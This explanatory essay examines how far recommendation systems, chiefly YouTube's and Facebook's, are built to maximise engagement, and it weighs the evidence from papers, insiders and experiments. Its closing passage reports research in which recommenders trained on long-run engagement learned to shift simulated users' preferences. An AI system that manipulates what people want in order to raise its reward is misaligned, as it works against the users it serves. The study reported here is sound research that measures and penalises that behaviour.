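# Do recommendation systems and chatbots aim for maximum engagement? The evidence and its limits

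## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Recommendation systems are programs that select which posts, videos, songs or products a person sees online, and in what order. They run the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which billions of people use. Most of these services make their money from advertising and earn more when people stay longer. Critics have long argued that the software is designed to get as many clicks, comments and minutes from users as it can. Some now say the same of chatbots, which write replies instead of selecting posts, but which companies can also tune to users' reactions.

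The philosopher Michael Klenk made this suspicion an explicit premise in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020), writing that existing work "strongly suggests that some ISAs [intelligent software agents] aim for maximum engagement". Klenk argued that a system with this aim manipulates people, because it picks whatever gets them to act, regardless of whether it shows them a reason to. Klenk took the evidence for the premise from a review, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman's *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018), and granted that very few studies had looked at what the designers of such systems intend.

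### What the words mean

An intelligent software agent is a program that chooses what to show or say to a user, receives a reward that depends on what the user does, and learns from the result. In the standard example from Burr and colleagues, a recommender picks from a vast catalogue the video that a given user is most likely to click. A fitness tracker whose reward depends on its owner exercising is also an intelligent software agent, because the definition doesn't require the reward to be based on engagement. The designer decides what counts as reward, so finding out whether agents aim for engagement requires examining each system.

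Engagement is recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time, session length and return visits. Writers differ over how much of this to include. Klenk describes it as the probability that a user clicks a link. Tom Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), a practitioner's account of how platforms order their feeds, counts only actions on single items. It treats retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, as separate from engagement and more important to companies. A company that gives up clicks today to have more users next year has stopped maximising engagement in Cunningham's sense, but may still be maximising it in the wider sense that includes return visits. The wider sense is more generous to Klenk and fits the worry better, since the worry is about people's time and attention rather than links.

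A revealed preference is inferred from what someone does, while a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by sixteen researchers and industry veterans, gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it, though the guest had hoped to eat less. Neither kind of preference is a perfect guide, because people comment on posts they hate as well as posts they love, and surveys reach only a small share of users. Cunningham also reports that when platforms ask users, they have often been disappointed to find them fairly positive about hyper-partisan or crude material that the companies would rather not show.

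Influence is reasons-responsive when the influencer chose the method because it shows a person the reasons they have for acting. An example is telling a smoker to stop because experts agree that smoking causes cancer. Baking biscuits before a house viewing so that the smell puts buyers in a good mood is not reasons-responsive. Buyers may have excellent reasons to take the house, but the seller chose the smell for its effect on their mood, and it gives them no information about the house's condition.

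### How a ranking system works

The details of recommendation systems are proprietary, but the outline is well known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces it together from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The system first removes items that break the platform's rules. A quick, rough selection then cuts perhaps millions of items to about 500 candidates. Machine-learning models predict how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each candidate, among other actions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that the models base these predictions on how similar users behaved towards similar posts. A formula combines the predictions into one score per item, and the system sorts the items by score. A last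 pass usually adds variety, so that one author does not fill the screen.

In its simplest form the ranking formula is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of action 1 × predicted probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × predicted probability of action 2) + …

On a hypothetical platform, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10, and a report to the moderators −100. Two posts are candidates for the top place.

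| Term | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Report | −100 | 0.0001 | −0.01 | 0.002 | −0.20 |
| **Score** | | | **0.19** | | **0.25** |
| User calls it worthwhile | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| **Score with that term** | | | **0.79** | | **0.65** |

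On the three actions alone, B scores higher than A. It has half the predicted likes and twenty times the predicted reports, but it also has four times the predicted comments, which outweigh both. Suppose the company then surveys some of its users, trains a model on their answers to predict whether any other user would call a post worthwhile, and adds that prediction to the score with weight 1. A now scores higher, by 0.79 to 0.65, although the predictions for likes, comments and reports haven't changed.

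The effect of the new term depends on its weight. At any weight below 0.3, B would still come first, and the company could truthfully announce that it ranks by what people find worthwhile even though the order of these two posts stayed the same. The weights alone also don't show how much each term matters. The survey term, at weight 1, gives post A six times as many points as the comment term does at weight 10, because people would call a post worthwhile far more often than they would comment on it.

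Real formulas contain many more terms, some unrelated to the user's behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on feeds and authenticity, reproduces a sample formula from Thorburn and colleagues that subtracts points for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. They therefore state that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement".

### Where an aim can sit

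Saying that a recommendation system or chatbot "aims" at something doesn't specify which part of it has the aim. There are at least three candidates, and their aims can differ.

The prediction models are trained for accuracy. A model is rewarded for correctly predicting whether a user will comment, and a correct "no" counts as much as a correct "yes", so training doesn't reward it for causing comments. The distinction is less clear in one newer design that Moehring and colleagues describe. Engineers first assign a value to each kind of past behaviour, which builds the company's priorities into the training data, and then train a network to predict that value directly.

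A recommendation system's priorities are usually set in its ranking formula. The formula's weights make the system favour items that are predicted to draw comments, for example, which is what people in the industry mean by optimising for engagement. Staff may set the weights by judgement or have an algorithm tune them to improve a single overriding measure, such as retention, that isn't in the formula.

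The launch metric is the number a company uses to decide whether to keep a change. Typically, the company gives the new version to some users and the old one to others, then compares the results. Cunningham says that platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement for it, while individual teams often get targets for short-term engagement because it is easier to measure. Leaders and teams at the same company may therefore have different aims. Moehring and colleagues recommend looking at the metrics by which a company judges its product teams, since it may track thousands of numbers but ties pay and recognition to only a few. No platform disclosed those metrics when they wrote.

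A company can therefore be more focused on engagement than its formula suggests. Facebook demotes clickbait headlines and copied posts, even though they get plenty of clicks. Cunningham reports that in most cases experiments confirmed that these demotions brought more users back in the long run. If a company keeps a quality term in its formula because the term raises retention, that term serves engagement in the wide sense.

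Even when we know a system's target, we may not know why the company chose it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give two compatible explanations of YouTube's move from counting clicks to counting watch time: it spared viewers misleading thumbnails, and it made room for more advertising.

### How much the claim says

The word "maximum" makes Klenk's claim about the systems' aim about as strong as it can be, but "some" means a single system with that aim would make the sentence true.

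The weakest version of the claim is that engagement is one of a system's aims. A positive weight on likes is enough to show this, and it is true of nearly every large social feed. A stronger version is that engagement is the main aim, so the company usually chooses it over other things it wants when they conflict. Showing this requires evidence of how the company handles those conflicts, not just a list of the factors the system weighs. The strongest version is that the company maximises engagement and accepts no loss of it for the sake of anything else. One deliberate sacrifice refutes this for the system in question, unless the company expected to recover the lost engagement later. Cunningham describes such sacrifices. Platforms limit nudity, abuse and hate speech even where this loses them daily users, partly out of a sense of duty and partly because advertisers, app stores and regulators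 object to such content.

Some apparent contradictions disappear when the versions of the claim are kept apart. Luke Thorburn and Jonathan Stray helped write both the statement that no real platform optimises solely for engagement and, three years later, *Better Feeds*, which calls "maximizing predicted engagement" one of the most prevalent approaches in the industry. The two are consistent because engagement is the core of the formula but not all of it. The difference is serious for Klenk's argument, which depends on engagement crowding out any concern with reasons, because engagement crowds out less when the formula includes other aims.

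### Kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to find is the business model, which Klenk also cites. A company that sells advertising has an incentive to seek engagement, but companies can act on the same incentive to very different degrees.

Insiders can describe motives and launch metrics that outside tests can't measure. Klenk quotes Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, as saying that the thinking behind such applications was about how to consume "as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". This is one person's recollection, and it concerns the pull of likes and comments on people who post, not the weights in a ranking formula. Testimony from a group is less affected by one person's grudge or loyalty. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) came out of a workshop where eighteen people, from seven major platforms as well as universities,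 spent eight hours seeking agreement on what works. However, the agreed result doesn't show which company did what. Official statements deserve more suspicion than individual or group testimony. Cunningham describes platforms that give one reason for a policy and act on another, and that choose the wording of a survey question by how well the answers match their own internal measures of bad content.

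Published designs and code can show the ranking formula, or part of it, as it stood on the day of publication. When Twitter released its code in March 2023, Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the trained models and user data were missing, for privacy reasons, and that the code did not include the weights. Twitter kept the weights separately because they need frequent adjustment, and had to publish them on their own. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* adds that even someone with all the parts would have to test the system from outside, because it behaves differently for every user. European law requires large platforms to describe their recommenders, but Moehring and colleagues found that the descriptions list many signals, seldom give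 any idea of the weights, and never mention the metrics companies use to judge the result.

Internal documents are the best source on those metrics because they can record a team's targets, its test results and which version the company kept. They mostly come out through leaks and lawsuits, so someone with a purpose has usually selected them, and an employee's proposal may never have become policy. They can also be hard to interpret. In a leaked 2019 Facebook analysis, low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement, but Cunningham notes that it is unclear whether this held for all available posts or only for those that users saw. If the system already penalised low quality, users would have seen only the most engaging low-quality posts, and the pattern would be weak evidence about low-quality posts in general.

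An audit tests a system from outside by recording what it shows to real or simulated users. It establishes an effect, which is not enough to establish an aim. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* reports that Twitter's own researchers were confident that the service amplified right-wing voices but could only theorise about why. The cause might have been the algorithm or the way right-wing politicians write. If the company's own staff could not identify the cause, outsiders with test accounts will struggle to establish an intention. Audits are better at catching false statements, for instance by showing that pressing a platform's "not interested" button changes nothing.

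Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence about causes. According to Cunningham's summary, people who get a feed ranked by engagement typically spend at least 10 per cent more time on the service in the long run than people who get the newest posts first, and the number of daily users is 1 to 9 per cent higher. This shows that ranking by engagement raises engagement, but not that the company chose the design for that reason or that no other design would raise it more. Most changes also move clicks, time spent and retention in the same direction, so the results can't show which of them the company was trying to increase. The most useful cases are those in which these measures moved in different directions and a record survives of which version the company kept.

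## The 2018 review on which the claim rests

Klenk had no evidence of this kind to draw on. The support for the premise came from Burr and colleagues, a group at the University of Bristol that included a professor of artificial intelligence and a professor of philosophy. They reviewed examples of persuasive technology, without collecting new data, to build a clear vocabulary for the ethical and legal questions that arise when software influences people.

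### The model

The model comes from decision theory. An agent has a set A of possible actions, and its environment is in some state sᵢ. Each action can lead to several outcomes sⱼ. The agent has an estimate of how probable each outcome is, and a number, its utility, for how good the outcome would be. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

For every outcome, the agent multiplies the probability by the utility, and it adds up the results. It repeats this for each action and picks the one with the highest total:

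a* = argmax EU(a, sᵢ), taken over all a in A

For a recommender, the action is showing a particular video and the outcome is a click or no click. Burr and colleagues use the click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click, as their running example of a reward. If a click is worth 1 and no click is worth 0, the expected utility of showing a video is the probability that the user clicks it.

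In the model, the designer chooses a fixed utility function U, and the agent learns the probabilities. The formula works equally well with a different U. If the agent were rewarded only when a viewer later said the video was worth watching, it might show a different video, just as the survey term reversed the order of the two posts on the hypothetical platform.

This model defines an agent as something that maximises, so the "maximum" in Klenk's "maximum engagement" comes partly from the choice of model. The claim could be made without observing a company refuse to trade engagement for anything else. Burr and colleagues call the model idealised and note that real systems rely on shortcuts, often without computing the outcomes of each action at all.

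### Ways of getting the click

An agent whose reward depends on a user can obtain it in several ways. Burr and colleagues call it coercion when the agent removes options or attaches conditions to them, for instance by making people watch a promotional video they can't skip. In deception, the agent leaves the options in place but misrepresents their value, as clickbait does.

The review classes everything else as persuasion, which it divides into trading and nudging. In trading, the agent offers what the user wants because that also serves its own goal. A hotel website might ask whether price or location matters more, then recommend hotels the customer is likely to book. Nudging uses people's predictable biases, through default settings, the order of a list or emotional associations, without much changing the costs of the options. It can be good for the person, as when a fitness tracker reminds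 its owner that the bedtime they set is approaching.

Long use may also change the user. People who see only the articles they are likely to click may mistake them for a fair sample of opinion, which alters their beliefs. Repeated small rewards may change what people want, in the worst case through addiction. Burr and colleagues call these second-order effects and stress that they can be unintended.

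An agent that seeks clicks could end up doing any of this. A news site can raise its traffic with articles that readers value or with headlines that mislead them, and an agent that observes only clicks can't distinguish between the two. A click shows only that the item, in the review's words, "was considered rewarding enough to click". This is a good argument that click-seeking agents are risky, but it isn't evidence of how many exist.

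### Where the engagement goal comes from

Burr and colleagues say "we assume" that the user has some need and that the recommender has the goal of increasing clicks, shares, likes or something similar. They add that "any other measure of 'success' could be used". This is an ordinary way to set up a model, but the engagement goal is therefore an assumption, and they did not measure the goal of any deployed system.

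The 2018 review gives reasons to think the assumption is realistic. One is the incentive that advertising creates, although the review notes that a company could still model what users get out of the service. The review also cites former industry insiders who had begun to warn about their own products.

The 2018 review describes the objective of Google's advertising auction more fully than that of any other deployed system. Rather than maximising clicks, the auction combines the probability that a user will click an advertisement with the price the advertiser would pay for the click. Suppose one advertisement has a 4 per cent chance of a click at 50 pence, and another has a 1 per cent chance at £3. Their expected revenues are 2 pence and 3 pence, so the second wins despite being a quarter as likely to be clicked. This commercial goal is different from maximising engagement, though it may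 take no more account of the user's reasons for clicking than a count of clicks would.

Mobile games fit Klenk's premise better. Citing a 2015 magazine article, Burr and colleagues describe developers who can track a player's attention and adjust the game just before the player gets bored and quits. They infer that the developers' likely purpose is to keep people playing long enough to reach the parts of the game that cost money. If that is right, these developers do design for engagement, though as a route to purchases.

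### The evidence they cite

Sean Parker's 2017 remarks are the only direct testimony about aims that Burr and colleagues quote at length. Besides the line about consuming users' time and attention, Parker described likes and comments as "a little dopamine hit" that would get people to post more, and said that this exploited a weakness in human psychology. Klenk takes the statement as a sign that designers built the software to manipulate. But Parker was president of Facebook in 2004 and 2005, before the company introduced its News Feed in 2006. His remarks are decent evidence of what the founders wanted from the site, but poor evidence about the ranking systems Facebook built later.

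The figures on regret come from Time Well Spent, a campaign for less distracting technology, and Moment, an app that tracks phone use. Facebook users spent an average of 59 minutes a day on it, and 64 per cent regretted their use. The apps people regretted most also tended to be the ones they used most. Burr and colleagues do not report how many people were asked or how the question was worded, and people who install a tracker may well be unhappier with their habits than most. Because the figures measure only effects, they are consistent with a service built to maximise the time people spend on it, but also with one that people overuse the way they overeat, without a ranking system encouraging them.

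One of the three, Nello Cristianini, had co-written a paper about an experiment on news, *What Makes Us Click?* (2012), with Elena Hensinger and Ilias Flaounas. The researchers took the most-clicked stories from the "Top Stories" sections of six news outlets, including the BBC, and paired each with a less popular story from the same section on the same day. A program learned to score how appealing a story looked from its title and short description alone. It then predicted better than chance which of two stories would get more clicks in a further set from 33 British and American outlets. The researchers also ranked the 33 outlets by their appeal to the BBC's audience, and the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun all ranked above the BBC.

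Burr and colleagues ask why these readers don't just read the tabloids, and suggest that an agent trained on clicks learns what people can't resist instead of what they want. They may be right, but someone can also choose the BBC because they trust it and then click the liveliest headline on the page without finding it irresistible. In any case, the experiment couldn't reveal the aim of a deployed system, because the researchers built the program themselves and it didn't choose what anyone read. If the experiment is evidence about aims at all, it suggests that the BBC wasn't aiming for maximum engagement, since its editors were presumably not picking stories for maximum appeal of this kind.

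The best-known study they cite is an experiment on emotion, published in 2014 by Facebook researcher Adam Kramer with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. It covered 689,003 users, according to *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* explains that one group saw fewer posts with negative words, another saw fewer with positive words, and each had its own control group. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the opposite happened in the group that saw fewer negative posts. Kramer later said the effect was the smallest that could be detected statistically. The researchers measured emotion by counting words, which are at best a rough guide to feelings.

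This is evidence that a feed can affect what people write, but not of what the feed was for, because the researchers removed posts at random instead of letting the system rank them for its usual purpose. Kramer's explanation of why they ran the experiment is more relevant to Klenk's premise than the result is. In a statement printed in The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014), Kramer said they cared about Facebook's emotional impact and wanted to examine the common worry that happy posts make others feel left out. Kramer also mentioned a concern that friends' negativity "might lead people to avoid visiting Facebook", so at least one researcher there had return visits in mind. But Kramer wrote this during a public row, and it doesn't establish that anyone changed the ranking because of that concern.

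### Advertisements matched to personality

The largest numbers come from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They ran three advertising campaigns that together reached about 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Facebook didn't let advertisers target users by personality, so the researchers targeted them by their Likes, the pages and topics that users had marked as interests. A separate database linked millions of people's Likes to their scores on a personality questionnaire. Liking "Stargate", for example, was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

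In the first two campaigns, people at each end of a personality scale saw advertisements written for either their own type or the opposite type. The third campaign compared a game company's standard text with a version written for its existing, introverted audience. The ratios below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| Product | Trait | People reached | Clicks: matched against other text | Purchases or installs: matched against other text |
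|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Extraversion | 3,129,993 | 1.00 | 1.54 (390 purchases in all) |
| Crossword app | Openness to experience | 84,176 | 1.38 | 1.31 (500 installs) |
| Bubble-shooter game | Introversion | 534,250 | 1.30 | 1.15 (1,837 installs) |

Burr and colleagues cite increases of up to 40 per cent in clicks and up to 50 per cent in purchases as clear evidence that matching advertisements to personality can "significantly control a human user's behaviour". That conclusion is too strong. The two figures come from different campaigns, and the one that raised purchases by half did not increase clicks. In that campaign, about 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after seeing an advertisement matched to their personality, compared with about 10 in 100,000 after seeing a mismatched one. An agent rewarded for clicks, as in the running example, would have had no reason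 to match the advertisements to personality there.

Researchers also dispute the cause. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to advertisements. Facebook's delivery software selects who sees an advertisement within the advertiser's chosen audience, favouring the people most likely to respond. Two texts aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people. If the matched text reached keener shoppers, it would sell more even if its wording made no difference. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results.

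Later work supports the critics' account of how the platform behaves. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, warn that both companies' testing tools lack true random assignment. Moakler, Gordon and Hill (2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers on Meta, Facebook's parent company, compared versions of a campaign, and found clear differences between the audiences each version reached. They found no meaningful imbalance in 3,204 tests of another type, which compare people eligible to see an advertisement with a randomly chosen group who are not shown it. The audience differences in the first type of test make the size of the personality effect hard to trust, though they don't prove that uneven delivery produced the 2017 results.

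Either way, the campaigns concern the effects of a matching strategy that the researchers wrote into the advertisements. No agent discovered it while pursuing a goal of its own. The evidence about an aim comes from the delivery software that troubled the critics. Moakler and colleagues describe the uneven delivery as intentional, so this deployed system does look for the people most likely to respond. But it does so for advertisements, and the finding can't be extended to the ranking of friends' posts or videos.

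### What the reviewers themselves doubted

Burr and colleagues were more careful than Klenk's use of their paper might suggest. In a footnote, they exempt search engines from the usual pattern, because a search has gone well when the user finds the right link and leaves. Their most direct remark about the aims of social feeds, in the same footnote, is that these "do not seem to aim for short interactions", which is a much weaker claim than that they aim for the longest interactions possible.

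They also point out that most companies were not using fine-grained psychological targeting and preferred simpler nudges, such as Amazon presenting the Kindle edition of a book ahead of the paperback. They judged the evidence on addiction inconclusive. One study with positive findings had used a modified definition of dependence and a sample of college students, and several reviews had found too little evidence to call heavy social media use a behavioural addiction.

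The evidence on polarisation was mixed too. Researchers working with Facebook found that its feed only slightly reduced how many opposing views people saw, and that people's choice of friends mattered more. Another group found that polarisation in the United States had grown more among people over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39, who use social media far more. Neither finding shows what the feeds aimed for, but both make it harder to infer a ruthless pursuit of engagement from supposedly dramatic effects on polarisation.

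### Inferring aims from business models

Klenk knew that the model was an assumption and wrote that readers should accept the claims about engagement only if it is the right model of these agents. Yet Klenk then took it "to establish" that some agents aim at maximising engagement, which it can't do because it assumes that goal. Klenk also noted a shortage of studies on what such agents or their designers intend, and named Burr and colleagues as the one exception. But Burr and colleagues had assumed the engagement goal, so their paper adds little evidence about intent.

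To fill the gap, Klenk called for more empirical work and proposed studying companies' business models, stated aims and actual strategies. Klenk thought the advertising businesses of Facebook and Google already suggested that the companies' real intention was to maximise engagement.

Advertising income is some evidence that a system aims for engagement, since it would be surprising if a large advertising-funded feed gave engagement no weight. But Google is a poor example, because its advertising income is compatible with quite different goals for the software. It sells advertising on its search engine, where a good visit can be short, and on YouTube, where a long visit brings more chances to show advertisements. A company can also have a reason to seek engagement without selling advertising. For example, a company that sells extras inside a game has a reason to keep people playing.

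A business model can also stay the same while the software changes. YouTube sold advertising both before and after it moved from clicks to watch time, so someone reasoning from its income alone would have missed the change.

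## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

Until 2012, YouTube suggested videos that were likely to get views, which started with a click. The company announced a change in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), a post for video creators. It wrote that the old approach had rewarded whatever attracted clicks, such as thumbnails showing cleavage. It would now suggest videos that increased the time viewers spent watching, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". YouTube soon made the same change to search results, as Adweek reported in *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

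YouTube's 2012 post supports both explanations Gamba and colleagues give for the move to watch time, which are better videos for viewers and more room for advertising. YouTube wrote that longer watching was a signal of happier viewers and created more chances to earn revenue for its partners. It also wanted to become the most important medium in more people's lives. People were watching over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day.

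*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a later account by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, gives only the viewer's side. It describes a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like Wimbledon footage and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. A system that counts clicks records this as a success. When YouTube added watch time to its recommendation system, views immediately dropped by 20 per cent, but the company kept the change.

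This is a rare case in which two measures of engagement moved in opposite directions and we know which one the company preferred. If engagement means the probability of a click, as Klenk describes it, YouTube stopped maximising it in 2012. But YouTube gave up clicks to get more viewing time, so it was still pursuing engagement in the wider sense.

### A billion hours a day

The best evidence that YouTube wanted as much viewing as it could get is an internal target, which Goodrow describes in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book about corporate goal-setting. In 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". The following year they set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and reached it a couple of months early. The 4 billion hours a month in the 2012 post is about 133 million a day, so the goal required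 viewing to grow more than sevenfold. Partway through that period, Business Insider reported that watch time was growing by 50 per cent a year.

Goodrow's example in Doerr's book shows what the watch-time target meant for ranking. A one-minute video teaches you to tie a bow tie. A ten-minute video is full of jokes, and you may or may not be able to tie one by the end. Goodrow's colleagues at Google Search would rank the short video first, but Goodrow wanted YouTube to favour the long one. Someone who searched for instructions has a good reason to prefer the short video, so Goodrow's preference comes close to the disregard for reasons that worries Klenk. Goodrow's defence was that viewers are happier when they watch for longer.

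The same chapter describes an exception. YouTube stopped recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos, and after three weeks watch time had fallen slightly. The company kept the policy because it thought viewers were better off, and within three months watch time had recovered and grown. Goodrow's 2021 post mentions only the rise, which it puts at 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. If the fuller account is right, YouTube accepted a loss of watch time without knowing it would be recovered. That counts against the strongest version of Klenk's claim, though the loss was small and the account relies on the memory of the executive responsible for the target.

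### Predicting watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the software from this period. One neural network picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and a second one ranked them. The ranking score was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression (one showing of a video's title and thumbnail to a user). Engineers kept adjusting the score based on live tests.

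The difficulty is that most impressions lead to no click and therefore no watching. Covington and colleagues handle this with a modified logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes:

1. Each impression is a training example, positive if the user clicked and negative otherwise.
2. A positive example gets a weight equal to the minutes the user watched. A negative example gets a weight of 1.
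3. The model learns the odds of a positive example, meaning the total weight of the positives divided by the total weight of the negatives.

For N similar impressions, of which k led to clicks with watch times T₁ to Tₖ, the learned odds are

odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The true average watch time per impression has the same numerator, but its denominator is N. When clicks are rare, N − k is close to N, so the odds are a good estimate of the average.

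Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks, and those viewers watch for 5 minutes on average. The clicks get a total weight of 20 × 5 = 100, and the 980 showings without a click get a weight of 1 each. The odds are 100/980, or about 0.102, while the true average watch time is 100/1,000, or 0.1 minutes per showing. The estimate is 2 per cent too high. With 300 clicks it would be 43 per cent too high, so the method depends on clicks being rare, which they were.

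A clickbait video might get 60 clicks from 1,000 impressions but hold people for only a minute. A system that ranks by clicks would put it first, because it has three times as many clicks as the first video. The watch-time system puts it second, because its odds are only 60/940, or about 0.064.

The system pursues watch time by ranking videos by the regression's output, but it considers only time spent on the video being ranked. In the 2012 post, YouTube promised to take later views into account too, but the formula has no term for what a viewer does after the video ends.

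### Adding satisfaction

Watch time doesn't show whether viewers found that time worthwhile. In a 2021 post, Goodrow gives an example from his own experience of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or a recipe. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. It trains a model on these responses to predict everyone else's ratings, and keeps some responses out of the training to check the predictions.

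This is a real change because the system now uses a stated preference, but valued watch time is still measured in minutes. An hour-long video rated four stars contributes twelve times as much as a five-minute video rated five. Viewers also rate one video at a time, so someone could give four stars to every video they watched in a night and still regret staying up late to watch them.

The change affected YouTube's metrics as well as its ranking. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was introducing a measure called "quality watch time", though it had not settled how it would work. YouTube uses such measures to decide how to pay staff and how to build its recommender. Its help page on the recommendation system now lists two goals, helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. When a YouTube product manager explained the system to creators, Social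 Media Today summarised its key aim as keeping users coming back. The two descriptions are compatible, but neither shows which goal YouTube would prioritise if satisfying viewers conflicted with bringing them back.

YouTube also demotes some videos that viewers like. Goodrow notes that a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. Human evaluators rate the quality of information in a sample of videos, and a model extends their judgements to the rest. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, American viewers spent 70 per cent less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

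A system that maximised watch time or survey scores alone would not include this rule. It is less clear whether the rule reduces YouTube's engagement or revenue. Goodrow says that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, that many advertisers avoid them, and that "responsibility is good for business".

### Two kinds of prediction, one score

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how the engineers combined the two aims. Their model ranks the videos that YouTube suggests beside the one a person is watching. It predicts "engagement" behaviours, such as clicks and time spent, separately from "satisfaction" behaviours, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. The second group is broader than survey answers, since it includes likes, which most definitions count as engagement. The system multiplies the predictions together, with weights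 that engineers set by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction.

YouTube has not published the weights, which could largely determine how videos rank. Suppose that the score is predicted watch time multiplied by predicted rating, and that each weight is an exponent, a common way of weighting a product. Video A has a predicted watch time of 8 minutes and a predicted rating of 2 stars, and video B has 5 minutes and 4 stars. With both exponents at 1, B ranks higher, with a score of 20 to A's 16. If only the rating's exponent changes, to 0.3, A ranks higher, with about 9.8 to B's 7.6.

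Zhao and colleagues mainly changed the network's structure. In the old design, all the predictions shared inner layers, which works badly when the predicted behaviours are only weakly related. The new design has several smaller networks, called experts, and training determines how much each prediction draws on each expert. In live tests on YouTube, a version with eight experts raised the time people spent watching recommended videos by 0.45 per cent and survey ratings by 3.07 per cent. Enlarging the old design to the same size raised them by only 0.1 and 1.89 per cent.

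Satisfaction scores were among the measured outcomes, and they improved more than watch time did. Because both rose, the test doesn't show how much watch time YouTube would give up for higher satisfaction. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues corrected for people's tendency to click whatever is near the top of the list. They reported only the engagement metric for this experiment, which rose by 0.24 per cent.

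### Predicting the next action and planning over many

Zhao and colleagues' model scores each video by what the viewer will probably do with it. A planning system also counts what the viewer does afterwards. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, built one for YouTube with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions pay off over time. The system credits each recommendation with the total

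R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards from the viewer's next steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose video A would hold a viewer for 6 minutes, after which they leave, while video B would hold them for 4 minutes and lead to another 5 minutes on a second video. A one-step system compares 6 with 4 and shows A. A planner with γ = 0.9 compares 6 with 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 and shows B. B's total is the same whether it led to the second video by introducing the viewer to a new hobby or by ending on a cliffhanger.

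Chen and colleagues' system added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, too short a period to capture whether someone returned the next week. It was one of many programs that proposed candidate videos, which a separate model ranked before anyone saw them. The exact reward is not public, but it reflected various user activities and was zero for a video nobody clicked.

Three successive changes improved the system in live tests. First, the system occasionally recommended videos it was less certain about, to learn from the results. Second, its training corrected for data from older recommenders, which had shown some videos far more than others. Third, its training was adjusted for a page that offers many videos at once.

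| Change | Time spent watching | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Less certain choices in the training data | +0.07% | not reported |
| Correction for older recommenders | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjustment for a page of videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Chen and colleagues say they aim to maximise "each user's long term satisfaction with the system", but they name clicks and watch time as the indicators of satisfaction. They took the larger number of videos in the second test as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. In the third test, people watched slightly fewer videos for longer, and the researchers counted that as a better experience too. None of the reported results includes a survey. This paper fits Klenk's premise much better than Zhao and colleagues' paper, although the two teams worked at the same company at about the same time.

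Planning also creates a new worry, because a system that counts future rewards can gain by changing what people want if their new tastes are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw, and trained recommenders to maximise engagement over a long period. The recommenders learned to shift those preferences. When the researchers penalised shifts outside a range they had defined as safe, such as how users would change without the system's interference, the recommenders avoided the manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

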